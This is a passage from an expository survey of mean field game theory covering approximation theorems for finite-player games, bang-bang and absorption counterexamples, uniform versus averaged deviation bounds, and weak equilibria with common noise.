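Carmona and Delarue derive a Lipschitz rule for the best action from strong convexity of the running cost in the action. Suppose the drift is a and the running cost of the action is κa². The Hamiltonian is then ay + κa², where y is the adjoint variable, and the best action is −y/(2κ). This rule becomes steeper as κ decreases. If actions must also lie between −1 and 1, the best action falls from 1 to −1 as y rises from −2κ to 2κ. At κ = 0 it jumps from 1 to −1 at y = 0, which is called bang-bang control.

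The flocking game becomes an example if we replace the cost of effort with a speed limit. Each player chooses a drift between −1 and 1 at no cost, starts at 0, has noise of size 1, and wants to finish near the crowd's average. In the MFE the average stays at 0 and each player moves toward 0 at full speed, so the drift jumps from 1 to −1 at 0.

The jump has little effect here. The other players' average is independent of player 1's state and has mean 0, so a deviator who sees only their own state cannot gain. A deviator who sees everyone can aim at a forecast of the final average, which is typically of order 1/√N away from 0. This rule differs from the equilibrium rule only while the deviator is between 0 and the forecast, which is a share of the time of order 1/√N. A player moving the wrong way during that time loses only order 1/√N per unit of time. The gain is therefore of order 1/N, as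 in the original flocking game.

Guo and Lee (2019), in *Stochastic Games and Mean Field Games with Singular Controls*, proved an approximation theorem for a class of games with such jumps. Players can push their state up or down at a limited speed and pay a fixed price per unit of push, so the best choice is to push at full speed or not at all. The drift and the running cost also contain averages of pairwise effects. Guo and Lee assume that the feedback φ never increases with the state:

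(x − y)(φ(x) − φ(y)) ≤ 0.

This replaces the Lipschitz condition in the coupling argument. If a player is above their copy, the rule never gives the player a greater upward velocity than the copy, so it cannot widen the gap. The remaining terms are Lipschitz, and a player's gain from deviating is of order 1/√N. The same strategies form an approximate equilibrium when the finite game has no speed limit, with an additional error that vanishes as the speed limit in the mean field game rises.

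The Lipschitz assumption suits players who want to stay near some target, but it excludes players who want to finish far from the average, whose best strategy is to move away from it at full speed.

### Changing the probabilities instead of the path

*A probabilistic weak formulation of mean field games and applications* (Carmona and Lacker, 2013) avoids comparing paths. It keeps the path fixed and lets each control change the path's probability distribution, whereas in the usual formulation the noise is given and each control produces a different path.

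Start with a path that has no drift, dX = σ dW, where W is a Brownian motion. For a control with drift b, let θ = σ⁻¹b, and give each path the weight

Z = exp( ∫ θ · dW − ½ ∫ |θ|² dt ).

The weights average 1, so they define new probabilities. By Girsanov's theorem, W′(t) = W(t) − ∫₀ᵗ θ ds is a Brownian motion under these probabilities. Substituting W′ into the first equation gives dX = b dt + σ dW′, which is the controlled motion.

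For example, let σ = T = 1 and let the control be a constant drift of 1, with the path starting at 0. The weight is then exp(X(1) − ½). Paths that end at 1 become 1.65 times as likely, and those that end at −1 become 0.22 times as likely.

The feedback rule enters Z only through integrals, so it can be discontinuous and only has to be measurable, as essentially every rule one can write down is. But the noise has to act in every direction. If σ = 0, the path without drift never leaves its starting point, and changing the weights cannot make it move.

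### The approximation theorem

Carmona and Lacker maximise rewards. In terms of costs, their main assumptions are:

- The actions form a compact convex set.
- The noise coefficient σ is invertible and depends only on time and the player's own path.
- The drift b doesn't depend on the crowd, and σ⁻¹b is bounded.
- The costs are continuous in the action and the distribution, at least at those distributions of paths that have the same zero-probability events as the path without drift. Their growth is also limited.
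- The set of actions that minimise the Hamiltonian is always convex.

The drift and costs may depend on the player's whole history, and the costs need not be continuous in the player's state. A cost may therefore depend on a player's rank, meaning the share of players whose state is lower. This share jumps when one player overtakes another, but under these assumptions the noise keeps players from bunching at a single point, so the share varies continuously with the distribution near the equilibrium.

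If all players use the feedback from an MFE, no player can gain more than ε_N by deviating, even if that player observes everyone's state, and ε_N tends to zero. The proof has four steps.

1. Since the drift doesn't contain the crowd, the N paths are independent draws from the equilibrium law. Coupling is unnecessary.
2. By the law of large numbers and the continuity of the costs, replacing the actual crowd by the equilibrium flow changes the expected cost by an amount that tends to zero.
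3. Let player 1 deviate. The paths stay the same, and only their probabilities change, by a weight Z that contains player 1's change of drift. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under the new probabilities is at most √E[Z²] times the root mean square error under the old ones. (Carmona and Lacker use the similar Hölder inequality, which requires less of the costs.) If c is the largest possible change in σ⁻¹b, then √E[Z²] is at most e^(c²T/2).
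4. Against the fixed equilibrium flow no strategy does better than the MFE feedback, even if it uses the other players' noise. The deviation gain is therefore at most twice the largest error in steps 2 and 3.

In the flocking game with a speed limit, the drift can change by at most 2, so the factor in step 3 is at most e² ≈ 7.4 for every N and every deviation. Like Gronwall's factor, it grows exponentially with the length of the game, but it doesn't depend on how smooth the rule is.

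The theorem gives no general rate, since continuity alone doesn't provide one. Carmona and Lacker prove a bound of order 1/√N for a model in which traders move a price through the average of a function of their trading rates.

The theorem does not cover the original flocking game or most other linear-quadratic games, because their actions are unbounded. It also excludes drifts that depend on the crowd. Carmona and Lacker state that similar results hold for such drifts if σ⁻¹b is Lipschitz in the distribution, measured by total variation, and the costs satisfy stronger continuity conditions. They omit the proof because it is long and the result seems "suboptimal". Noise removes the need for a Lipschitz feedback, but they still use a Lipschitz condition to limit how much one deviating player affects the crowd.

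Lacker (2018), in *On the convergence of closed-loop Nash equilibria to the mean field game limit*, also allows the drift to depend on the crowd. He assumes that the drift and costs are bounded and continuous, and that the noise is constant and acts in every direction. Under some further conditions, every MFE with a nonrandom flow is a limit of approximate equilibria in which players may respond to everyone's state.

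### Equilibria with rough feedback rules

These theorems take an MFE as given, so a separate proof is needed that one exists when the best rule is not Lipschitz. Lacker (2014), in *Mean field games via controlled martingale problems*, proved existence under weak assumptions, with a feedback that is only measurable and depends only on time and the current state. His result allows the noise to vanish and to depend on the action and the crowd.

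Lacker enlarges the set of strategies to relaxed controls, which pick a probability distribution over actions at each time. The unknown is then the joint law of the control and the path. Lacker describes this law by a martingale problem, which requires that, for every smooth function φ, the change in φ(X) minus the accumulated expected rate of change due to the drift and noise be a martingale. The expected cost is linear in the joint law, and Kakutani's theorem gives a fixed point even when players have several best responses.

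Next, we turn the relaxed control into an ordinary feedback by replacing the drift at each time and state with its average over all paths that pass through that state at that time. By a mimicking theorem, some process with this averaged drift has the same distribution as the original at every time. Under a convexity assumption, some action produces the averaged drift (and noise) at no greater cost. The crowd's distribution doesn't change, so the result is still an MFE.

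Suppose, for example, that players start at 0, have noise of size 1, and each toss a coin to decide whether to drift right or left at speed 1 forever. Among players at x, the average drift is tanh(x) at every time. If everyone uses the feedback tanh(x) instead, the distribution of players at each time is the same as before. With a running cost of a²/2 for drift a, the expected cost up to time 1 falls from 0.5 to about 0.16.

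Lacker's theorem proves only existence. When the noise vanishes, a measurable rule may not determine how the players move in the finite game. For example, if the rule is to move away from 0 at full speed, a player at 0 could go either way.

### Games in which players drop out

*N-player games and mean field games with absorption* (Campi and Fischer, 2016) studies games in which a player leaves permanently on reaching the edge of a given region, as a firm might default when its assets fall too low. The remaining players respond to the average of some function over those still in the game. A player's costs stop when it leaves, so two nearly identical paths can have very different costs if one just reaches the edge and the other just misses it.

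Their approximation theorem assumes noise in every direction, a compact convex action set, and bounded drift and costs. It also assumes that the part of the drift that the player doesn't control is Lipschitz in the state and in the survivors' average. The feedback may be discontinuous, provided that at almost every time a path without drift has probability zero of being at a discontinuity. The bang-bang rule that jumps at 0 meets this condition, because a Brownian path has probability zero of being at 0 at a given later time. For any ε > 0, the MFE feedback then gives an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough. *N-player games and mean-field games with smooth dependence on past absorptions* (2019) extends this work to drifts and costs that grow linearly, and to games in which past departures still affect the survivors.

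Noise is essential here because a Brownian path that reaches a smooth boundary crosses it immediately. With probability one, a small shift of the path therefore changes its exit time only slightly.

Campi and Fischer give a counterexample without noise, in a game that runs from time 0 to time 2. Independent fair coin tosses set each player's starting position and permanent label to 1 or −1. The position changes at rate a − D, where the player chooses a between −1 and 1. The drag D is the absolute value of the average label of the players still in the game, capped at 1/4. A player loses 1 per unit of time in the game, and a further 1 + (time × position)/12 on leaving or at time 2, whichever comes first.

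The edge of the region is at position 1 + e^(t−1) at time t. Only a player who starts at 1 and moves right at full speed without drag can reach it. This player is at 1 + t at time t and touches the edge only at time 1, at position 2.

1. In the mean field game, half the labels are 1 and half are −1, so there is no drag. A player who starts at 1 should move right and leave at time 1, which costs 1 + 1 + 2/12 ≈ 2.17. The best they can do by staying is to move left throughout, which costs 2.83.
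2. A player who starts at −1 can't reach the edge and should move left throughout. Labels don't affect who leaves, so the survivors' average label remains 0, and these strategies form an MFE.
3. Now take an odd number of players. Their labels can't balance, so D is positive. With 101 players D is about 0.08 on average, and a player who starts at 1 and moves right is at 2 − D at time 1, just short of the edge. Nobody leaves.
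4. The MFE feedback tells players to move left after time 1, so these players return almost to where they started and pay for the full two units of time.

| Player who starts at 1 | Cost in the mean field game | Cost in the finite game, N odd |
|---|---|---|
| Right until time 1, then left | 2.17 | 3.17 − D/3 |
| Left throughout | 2.83 | 2.83 − D/3 |

In the finite game, moving left throughout saves these players 1/3. Since half of all players start at 1, the expected gain from deviating is 1/6 for every odd N. Campi and Fischer prove that it is at least 1/12. With 1,000,001 players, the typical miss is only 0.0008, but the expected gain is still 1/6. If N is even, the labels can balance exactly, but the probability of this is 8% for 100 players and tends to zero as N grows.

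The drift, the feedback and the cost functions in this example are all Lipschitz. The problem is the time of departure, which jumps from 1 to 2 when a path falls short of the edge by any amount. The equilibrium path passes exactly through the point where this jump occurs. The starting positions also matter, since half the players start where they can only just reach the edge at full speed. Campi and Fischer point out that without the absorbing edge, the approximation theorem holds even when there is no noise.

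## Does the guarantee cover every player or only the average one?

The expected gain of 1/6 in Campi and Fischer's game without noise was an average over players, half of whom could save 1/3 and the rest nothing. An average over starting positions can be much smaller than the gain available from some of them.

Most approximation theorems bound an average of this kind. For example, *Stationary Robust Mean-Field Games under Model Mismatches* (2026) compares strategies by their expected value when the starting state is drawn from the equilibrium distribution. Carmona and Delarue start all players at the same point, so they average only over the noise.

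Suppose a strategy is optimal from 99.9% of starting states, but a player who starts in one of the remaining 0.1% could save 10 by switching. The average saving from switching is then only 0.01. Yet in a game with 1,000 players, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them can save 10.

Peng and Rubinstein (2024), in *The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games*, distinguish an "ex-ante" approximate equilibrium, which limits a player's gain from deviating on average over their possible types, from an "every-type" one, which limits it for each type. Finding an every-type approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, while nobody had shown the ex-ante problem to be that hard.

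As *Equilibrium Learning in Combinatorial Auctions* (2021) notes, a strategy that is exactly optimal on average is also optimal for every type, except possibly for a set of types with probability zero. Otherwise the player could improve the average by changing strategy only for the types where it is not optimal. By the same reasoning, if a player can gain at most ε on average by changing strategy, a type with probability p can gain at most ε/p. In the example above, this bound is 0.01/0.001 = 10.

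With finitely many starting states, an averaged theorem covers every player once the population is large enough, though it may have to be very large. If the bound shrinks like 1/√N, making it 1,000 times smaller requires a million times as many players. With infinitely many starting states, some can be arbitrarily rare, so the argument gives no bound that holds for all of them.

The flocking game shows how this happens. Take λ = T = σ = 1, and let player 1 start at distance x from the crowd's expected starting point and see only their own state. The calculation used earlier for x = 0 now gives

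gain ≈ (1 + x²)/(4N²).

If 100 players have starting states with variance 1, a player can save about 0.00005 on average by deviating alone. But a player who starts at distance 200 can save about 1, which is only 0.01% of this player's cost of about 10,000. For any fixed number of players, the possible saving grows without limit as the starting distance increases.

### Judging a strategy from where the player starts

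In January 2026, Djete and Touzi proved approximation theorems that bound the gain from deviating for each starting state separately. They average player i's gain over the noise and the other players' starting states, given that player i knows their own starting state X_i(0). They then take the largest such gain over all players and all starting states within a certain distance of the origin.

An (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium of a game with N players is a set of strategies from which no player who starts within N^δ of the origin can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. This distance grows with the population. With 10,000 players and δ = 1/4, the condition covers every player who starts within 10 of the origin, but none who start further out.

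In these games a player's cost can be any suitably continuous function of the law of their final state given their starting state. It can be an expected cost, but it can also depend on the law in other ways, such as through its variance. Conditioning on the starting state then matters even before anyone deviates. If half the players start at 0, half start at 10, and nobody moves, the final state has variance 25 across the population but variance 0 given the starting state, because no player faces any risk.

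### A single step with a circular equation

Djete and Touzi begin with a game that lasts one period. Player i's new state is

X_i(1) = F(X_i(0), m_N, a_i, η_i),

where η_i is private noise and m_N is the empirical measure of all players' old states, new states and actions. The new states thus appear on both sides of the equation. Shops face this situation when each sets its price partly by the average of the prices they are all setting.

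Suppose X_i(1) = a_i + cX̄(1), where X̄(1) is the average new state. Averaging over the players gives X̄(1) = ā/(1 − c), where ā is the average action. If c = 0.9 and one of 100 players raises their action by 1, the average action rises by 0.01 but the average state rises by 0.1. At c = 1 there is no solution unless ā = 0.

Djete and Touzi therefore assume that F is Lipschitz in the distribution with a constant c below 1. This constant may depend on the player's starting state, action and noise. It may come close to 1, but rarely enough that the expected value of 1/(1 − c^q) is finite, where q is the larger of 1 and the order p of the Wasserstein distance W_p. This keeps the average amplification finite. They also assume that a player's new state grows at most linearly with the starting state and the noise, whatever the action and the crowd, so a deviator cannot jump arbitrarily far away.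 This growth condition excludes the linear example above, unless the crowd's effect has a cap.

Starting states don't have to be independent. It is enough that the empirical measure of starting states and equilibrium actions converges to its limit.

### Why a distant player disturbs the crowd

A player who starts at distance x from all the others, or who moves that far, shifts the players' empirical distribution by x/N^(1/p) in W_p. Djete and Touzi also use a distance W_0, the least average distance needed to move one distribution onto another when any distance above 1 counts as 1. One player can therefore shift the empirical distribution by at most 1/N in W_0.

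The table gives the shift that one such player causes among 10,000.

| Starting distance x | Shift in W_0 | Shift in W_1 | Shift in W_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 10 |

A player who starts at distance N^δ shifts the crowd by N^(δ − 1/p) in W_p, which tends to zero only if δ < 1/p, the condition in the theorem. If F is Lipschitz in W_p, with p between 1 and 2, the MFE strategies form an (ε, δ)-Nash equilibrium for every ε > 0 and every δ < 1/p once N is large enough. Under the stronger assumption that F is Lipschitz in W_0, the theorem covers all starting states.

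The average of the players' states is Lipschitz in W_1, so a model in which players respond to it allows δ up to 1. The average is not Lipschitz in W_0, because one distant player can move it a long way. The average of a bounded Lipschitz function of the states, such as tanh(x), is Lipschitz in W_0.

The proof follows the coupling argument, but conditions throughout on one player's starting state.

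1. Pair each player with a copy that takes the same action but faces the equilibrium distribution μ. If everyone has the same Lipschitz constant c and p = 1, the distance between the players' empirical measure and that of the copies is at most c/(1 − c) times the distance from the copies' empirical measure to μ.
2. Fix player 1's starting state anywhere within N^δ. The other copies still approach μ, and player 1 shifts the crowd by at most order N^(δ − 1/p).
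3. Let player 1 deviate. The growth condition keeps their new state within a constant multiple of 1 + |X_1(0)| + |η_1|, so the extra shift is of the same order.
4. The deviator may use everyone's starting state. But against the fixed distribution μ, this information is worth no more than a private random number, and the MFE strategy is already optimal among randomised strategies.

### A gap in the last step

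The proof shows that the laws of the player's final state in the finite game and the limit are close, then uses the continuity of the cost to conclude that the costs are close. This last step holds uniformly over starting states that move further out as N grows only if the cost is uniformly continuous. Djete and Touzi assume only continuity, so the theorem as printed can fail.

For example, let players start at independent standard normal positions, and let the cost be the expected square of the new state. Write D for the W_2 distance between the players' actual starting distribution and the normal law, capped at 1, and suppose that

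X_i(1) = X_i(0) + ½a_iD, with actions between −1 and 1.

In the infinite game D = 0, so actions have no effect and everyone choosing 0 is an MFE. In the finite game, a player who starts at x = N^0.4 makes D roughly N^(−0.1). Choosing −1 instead of 0 then saves about xD, which is of order N^0.3. This start is within the theorem's stated range, since p = 2 and 0.4 < 1/2. Yet the saving grows from about 14 with 10,000 players to about 62 with a million. As a share of the player's cost, which is x², it shrinks from 0.9% to 0.1%.

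The theorem holds for costs that are uniformly continuous in W_p, such as the expected value of a Lipschitz function of the final state.

### Who is left out?

The excluded players are rare if the starting distribution has thin enough tails. With standard normal starts, 10,000 players and δ = 1/4, the chance that anyone starts beyond 10 is about 10^(−19). More generally, if the starting states are independent draws from one distribution with a finite moment of order q > p, one can choose δ between 1/q and 1/p. Markov's inequality then shows that the probability that any player starts outside the covered region tends to zero as the number of players grows.

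The chance that some player falls outside can shrink slowly when the tails are heavy. If a player starts further out than R with probability R^(−3), and p = 2 and δ = 0.4, that chance is about 15% with 10,000 players and 6% with a million.

In a stationary model, the players' own behaviour produces the tail of the state distribution. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010), in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players*, studied games in which a state, such as a firm's product quality, has no upper limit. Their approximation requires a light-tailed equilibrium distribution, so that no single firm dominates to the point where its rivals could not reasonably ignore changes in its state. Earlier work assumed light tails, whereas Adlakha and colleagues derive them from conditions on the model that amount to decreasing returns to larger states. In one of their models, firms invest in quality,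 and the condition holds if each improvement adds less to profit than the one before. When returns increase instead, a few firms may take over the market, and the mean field equilibrium may then be a poor approximation or not exist.

### Continuous time

Djete and Touzi prove the same kind of theorem for controlled diffusions. The drift may depend on the player's starting and current states, and on the joint distribution of both across the population. There is no circular equation, because the population at time t affects only how players move afterwards. The Lipschitz constant of the drift can therefore be any size, and a constant from Gronwall's inequality replaces the factor c/(1 − c).

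The players' strategies are open-loop. Each player uses their own starting state and noise to compute where they would be if the crowd followed the equilibrium flow exactly, then takes the action that the MFE feedback prescribes there. The same action drives both the player's actual state and the computed one, even when the feedback rule jumps between them, so the coupling works with discontinuous feedback rules as long as the drift is Lipschitz. The theorem doesn't cover closed-loop play.

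The setting is restrictive in other ways too. The noise is a standard Brownian motion that neither the player nor the crowd can influence, the drift is bounded, and the players interact only through their states, not their actions. The cost depends only on the law of the final state given the start, and it must be bounded and convex in that law. Convexity excludes a penalty on variance, because a mixture of two laws with different means has a larger variance than the average of their variances. Djete and Touzi use convexity to show that an MFE exists, but not to compare the finite game with the limit. That comparison ends with the same continuity argument as in the one-period game, so it also needs uniformity when starting states are unbounded.

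### Bounded starting states and rates

Djete and Touzi point out that their result adds nothing when the state space is compact. If all players start within a radius R, any single player shifts the distribution of players by at most order N^(−1/p) in W_p. An averaged guarantee is then almost as good as a uniform one, provided that the gain from deviating varies continuously with the starting state, uniformly in N. A large gain at one starting state would imply a fairly large gain at all nearby ones, which together have a fixed positive probability, so the average gain could not tend to zero. The new theorems therefore matter for unbounded states, such as wealth or the positions of diffusing players.

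Neither theorem gives a rate. For a cost that is Lipschitz in W_p, the one-period argument suggests an error equal to the usual sampling error plus a term of order N^(δ − 1/p) for the player's own distance. With p = 1 and δ = 1/2, the second term is of order 1/√N. With p = 2 and δ = 0.4, it is of order N^(−0.1), and halving it would take 1,024 times as many players.

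## Which outcomes can approximate equilibria of large games converge to?

The approximation theorems start from a mean field equilibrium and use it to build strategies for a finite game. Here we start instead from an arbitrary approximate equilibrium of each finite game. In the game played once, the distribution of actions could only approach mean field equilibria. In games played over time, the distribution of the players may also approach a limit that remains random, even without a shock common to all players.

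Lacker (2014), in *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games*, identified all the possible limits for a broad class of games. Player i's state follows

dX_i = b(t, X_i, m_N, a_i) dt + σ(t, X_i, m_N) dB_i + σ_0(t, X_i, m_N) dB_0,

where B_0 is the common noise, a single Brownian motion that moves every player, as a recession might. Either kind of noise may be absent. The players' strategies are open-loop, but they may differ from player to player and may use everyone's starting state and noise.

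Lacker's first theorem concerns any sequence of ε_N-Nash equilibria of the N-player games with ε_N tending to zero. Some subsequence of the empirical measures m_N converges in distribution, and every such limit is a weak mean field equilibrium (MFE), whose flow of distributions may depend on randomness other than the common noise. His second theorem is the converse, that every weak MFE is the limit of some sequence of approximate equilibria.

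Most earlier convergence results required each player to use only their own state or noise. Lasry and Lions conjectured that convergence also holds when players have full information, and the first theorem confirms this for games with a deadline. The theorem also requires only that the players' average gain from deviating vanish, so a small group may be far from their best replies. For example, if 100 of 10,000 players could each save 1 by deviating and the others nothing, the average gain would be 0.01. *Non-exchangeable mean field games with moderate interactions and common noise* (2026) constructs approximate equilibria with the same kind of average guarantee for players who are not interchangeable.

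### Players who learn the flow as it unfolds

In an ordinary MFE, the flow is fixed and the players know all of it before the game starts, whereas in a weak MFE, the flow μ is random and the players learn it over time. The definition of a weak MFE has four requirements.

- The player's starting state and own noise are independent of the common noise and the flow.
- At time t, the control may use the player's starting state and the own noise, common noise and flow up to that time. The player may also randomise, but the randomisation can't carry information about the future.
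- No other such control has a lower expected cost against the same random flow.
- Given the common noise and the flow, the player's state at time t has distribution μ(t).

An MFE is called strong if the common noise determines its flow. Without common noise, the flow of a strong MFE isn't random, so strong MFEs are the ordinary MFEs.

### A random limit without common noise

Lacker gives an example in which the difference matters. The game runs from time 0 to time 2, and everyone starts at 0. Each player chooses a drift a between −1 and 1 at no cost and has independent noise of constant size. The terminal cost is −X(2)·z, where X(2) is the player's final position and z is the crowd's average final position. Players therefore want to finish on the same side of 0 as the crowd's average, as far from 0 as possible.

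A player's own noise is independent of z and has mean zero, so it doesn't affect the expected cost, which is minus the expected value of ∫a(t)z dt. The best action at time t is the sign of the expected value of z given what the player knows at that time. If this expected value is 0, all actions are equally good.

In an ordinary MFE, z is a known number. If it is positive, everyone moves right at full speed and the final average is 2. If it is negative, the final average is −2. If z = 0, doing nothing is a best reply and the average stays at 0. The only possible final averages are therefore −2, 0 and 2.

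Suppose that a fair coin lands just after time 1 and everyone sees it. The players do nothing until then. Afterwards they all move right at full speed if it came up heads, and left if it came up tails, so the final average is 1 or −1, each with probability 1/2. Before the coin lands, the expected value of z is 0, so waiting is optimal. After it lands, z has the same sign as the direction in which everyone is moving, so moving that way is optimal. This is a weak MFE, and no lottery over the ordinary MFEs can produce it, since none of them has a final average of 1 or −1.

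If the coin lands at time s instead, the same argument gives final averages of ±(2 − s), so every number between −2 and 2 is a possible final average in some weak MFE.

This happens because the players learn the sign of z later in the weak MFE than in a lottery over the ordinary MFEs with final averages 2 and −2. When the flow is fixed, the best control is to move in the direction of z's sign from the start, which requires knowing the crowd's position at time 2. In the weak MFE, a player at time 0.5 cannot follow this rule, because the coin that determines z has not landed. In the lottery, the players learn the result at the start and have two units of time to act on it, while in the weak MFE they have only one.

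### When random limits are only lotteries

Lacker contrasts this with systems in which nobody makes choices, such as the interacting players in the discussion of propagation of chaos, who all followed a given rule. There, every random limit is a lottery over solutions of the McKean–Vlasov equation. It doesn't matter when the lottery is resolved, because nobody has to make a decision before then.

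The same holds in a game without common noise if the best control against each fixed flow is unique and depends only on the flow up to the present. A player who learns the flow gradually can then act exactly as one who knows all of it. For example, suppose the only cost is a running cost that depends on time, the crowd and the action, and is strongly convex in the action. The best action at time t then depends only on the crowd at time t, so every weak MFE is a lottery over ordinary ones. Lacker verified the condition only in simple cases like this and calls it difficult to check.

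Monotonicity can rule out randomness altogether. In the coin example, players are rewarded for joining the crowd, which is the opposite of the Lasry–Lions condition. Reverse the terminal cost to X(2)·z and add a running cost of a²/2. Let e(t) be the expected value of z given what players know at time t. The best action is now −e(t), cut off at −1 and 1, so it never has the same sign as e(t). Since z is the integral of these actions,

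E[z²] = ∫ E[a(t)·e(t)] dt ≤ 0,

so z must be 0. No coin can move this crowd, because players who expected it to go right would go left.

More generally, Lacker assumes that the drift and noise are linear in the state and action and don't depend on the crowd, the running cost is strictly convex in the state and action, and the terminal cost is convex in the state. If the costs also satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition, and the part of the running cost that depends on the crowd doesn't depend on the action, then there is exactly one weak MFE, it is strong, and the whole sequence of approximate equilibria converges to it.

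### Why every limit is an equilibrium

The proof of the first theorem follows the same plan as the proof for the game played once, where the set of distributions was compact and the inequality defining equilibrium carried over to the limit. This proof is harder because the players choose whole paths of actions and the crowd's random flow may affect those choices.

1. Allow relaxed controls, since ordinary controls need not have limits. Suppose the drift is a and the running cost is (a² − 1)², and a player switches between 1 and −1 more and more rapidly. The player stays near 0 at no cost, but the ordinary control that stays there, a = 0, costs 1 per unit of time. The limit is the relaxed control that puts weight 1/2 on each of the actions 1 and −1 at every time.
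2. Choose a player at random. Strategies may differ, so Lacker considers the joint law of this player's starting state, noise, control and path, together with the common noise and the empirical measure. The empirical measure here records all players' noises, controls and paths.
3. Bound the players' effort. Lacker assumes that the running cost grows like |a|^q in the action, while the costs grow at most like |x|^p in the state, with p < q. In an approximate equilibrium, nobody can save much by switching to some fixed action. It follows that the average of E∫|a|^q dt over the players is at most a constant times 1 plus the average of E∫|a|^p dt. Since q exceeds p, both averages stay bounded as N grows.
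4. Extract a limit. Players with bounded effort are unlikely to move far in a short time. The joint laws from step 2 are therefore tight, meaning that they all put almost all their weight on the same compact set. By a standard theorem, some subsequence converges.
5. Check the dynamics. The state equation carries over to the limit. The players' starting states and noises are independent draws, so their empirical distribution becomes nonrandom, and in the limit a player's own noise is independent of the flow. For every N, averaging a quantity over the players is the same as integrating it against the empirical measure. In the limit, the flow is therefore the conditional law of a single player given the common noise and the flow.
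6. Check optimality. Suppose some control beat the limiting one by a fixed amount against the limiting flow. Lacker approximates it by a control with bounded actions that varies continuously with the flow, and lets player k use that control in the N-player game. Its input is a slightly modified crowd that leaves out player k. Player k cannot influence this crowd, because the others' actions are open-loop. The modified crowd differs from the real one by an amount that tends to zero, so player k's cost in the finite game is close to the cost in the limit. Averaged over all k, the deviation would save a fixed amount for large N, but the equilibrium condition forces the average saving to zero.

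Step 6 also uses Lacker's result that the original strategies' cost in the limit is at most the limit of their average costs in the finite games. If this were false, their average cost could be lower in the finite games than in the limit, which would invalidate the comparison.

The coupling proofs of Carmona and Delarue and others start from a chosen MFE and give an explicit bound on the deviation gain for each N. The compactness proof works without any information about the players' rules, which may be discontinuous and differ from player to player. However, it gives no convergence rate and no estimate of how many players are needed before the crowd resembles a weak MFE. As in the game played once, different subsequences may have different limits.

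A relaxed control in the limit can be replaced by an ordinary one if, at each time, state and crowd, the set of pairs (drift, cost) for which some action achieves that drift at that cost or less is convex. This condition fails in the example with running cost (a² − 1)², because the drifts 1 and −1 can be achieved at zero cost but their average, 0, cannot.

### Building the finite games back up

Lacker proves the converse by coupling. He draws a common noise and a flow from the weak MFE. Given these, he independently draws each player's starting state, noise, control and path from the flow. The real players use the same controls but respond to the actual crowd, and their paths stay close to the drawn ones because the drift and noise coefficients are Lipschitz. Since the weak MFE is optimal, every player's gain from deviating then tends to zero. This direction requires one further assumption,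 that the running cost is continuous in the state and the crowd, uniformly over all actions.

The finite game has no coin, so in a last step Lacker replaces any extra randomness with functions of the players' own starting states and noises. In the example, the players can agree to watch player 1's Brownian motion between times 1 and 1.01. If it rises over this interval, everyone then moves right until the end, and if it falls, everyone moves left. The final average is close to 0.99 or −0.99. Player 1 cannot manipulate the result, because the strategies depend on the noise and not on player 1's state.

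A player who deviates has three small advantages. Before time 1, they can watch the average of everyone's noise and drift in the same direction. Between times 1 and 1.01, they can guess the result of the coin before it is final. They can also take into account their own weight in the average. With noise of size 1, the total saving is at most about 0.13 for 100 players and 0.011 for 10,000, compared with an equilibrium cost of about −1. The saving tends to zero if the interval is made shorter as N grows.

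In every finite game, player 1's noise determines the coin, which is independent of every other player's noise. As N grows, the probability that a randomly chosen player is player 1 tends to zero, so in the limit the coin is independent of the representative player's noise.

These strategies are not symmetric, because player 1 has a special role, and not distributed, because everyone has to watch player 1's noise. Lacker notes that his general construction need not produce symmetric or distributed strategies, whereas the usual approximation theorem gives every player the same rule, based only on their own state. In this game, distributed strategies could not produce the random limit. The drift doesn't depend on the crowd, so players who used only their own noise would be independent, and by the law of large numbers their average would not be random in the limit.

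### Where weak equilibria came from

*Mean field games with common noise* (Carmona, Delarue and Lacker, 2014) introduced weak MFEs to prove that equilibria exist when a shock affects every player, not for games like the one with the coin.

With common noise, the flow can be random even in a strong MFE. Suppose we add the term σ_0 dB_0 to the dynamics of every player's state in the flocking game. The states affect costs only through the differences between players, and the common shock cancels in these differences. If the initial states have mean m, each player therefore steers toward m + σ_0B_0(t) instead of m, at the same rate as before. The common noise determines the resulting flow, so this MFE is strong.

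Lacker and Webster (2014), in *Translation invariant mean field games with common noise*, proved a correspondence between MFEs with and without common noise for a class of games that don't change when all players shift by the same amount. A strong MFE of the game without common noise gives a strong MFE of the game with it, and vice versa. The same holds for weak MFEs.

Most games have no such shortcut, and the unknown is then a flow for each possible path of the common noise B_0. Carmona and Delarue used Schauder's theorem to find an MFE without common noise, but the theorem needs a compact set of candidates, and the set of all flows that depend on the path of B_0 is too large to be compact in a useful way. Carmona, Delarue and Lacker therefore first discretise the common noise so that it has only finitely many possible outcomes. They find an equilibrium of this simpler game, make the discretisation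 finer and finer, and extract a limit.

In each discretised game, the common noise determines the flow, but this can fail in the limit. For example, if U is a random number between 0 and 1 and a coin shows heads when the k-th binary digit of U is 1, then U determines the coin for every k. As k grows, however, the joint distribution of U and the coin approaches that of U and an independent coin, because the digit depends on ever finer details of U. The flows of the discretised games may likewise depend on ever finer details of the common noise. The limit then contains randomness that the common noise doesn't explain, which the definition of a weak MFE allows.

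Carmona, Delarue and Lacker adapt a classical theorem of Yamada and Watanabe about stochastic differential equations to show that if any two weak MFEs driven by the same noise must coincide, then the weak MFE is unique and strong. The monotonicity condition of Lasry and Lions gives this uniqueness if each player also has only one optimal control. In *On first order mean field game systems with a common noise* (2020), Cardaliaguet and Souganidis call the requirement of a single optimal control "quite demanding" and write that it was known to hold only when the players' own noise acts in every direction or when the value function is convex in the state.

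Cardaliaguet and Souganidis found a strong solution in a case outside both categories, where players have common noise but no noise of their own. They assume a stronger form of the Lasry–Lions condition and work with the partial differential equations for the value function and the crowd. They remove the common noise by shifting every state by the common shock, as in the flocking game. The resulting equations still have random coefficients, because the costs now depend on the shock. Their solution also gives approximate equilibria of the N-player game if the Hamiltonian is quadratic in the gradient of the value function.

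Without monotonicity, one usually has to accept weak solutions. *Mean field games with common noise and degenerate idiosyncratic noise* (2022) proves that they exist when the players' own noise may vanish in some or all directions, assuming only mild regularity in the distribution. The proof again starts by discretising the noise. *Mean-field games with rough common noise* (2026) characterises weak MFEs with Brownian common noise by treating its paths one at a time.

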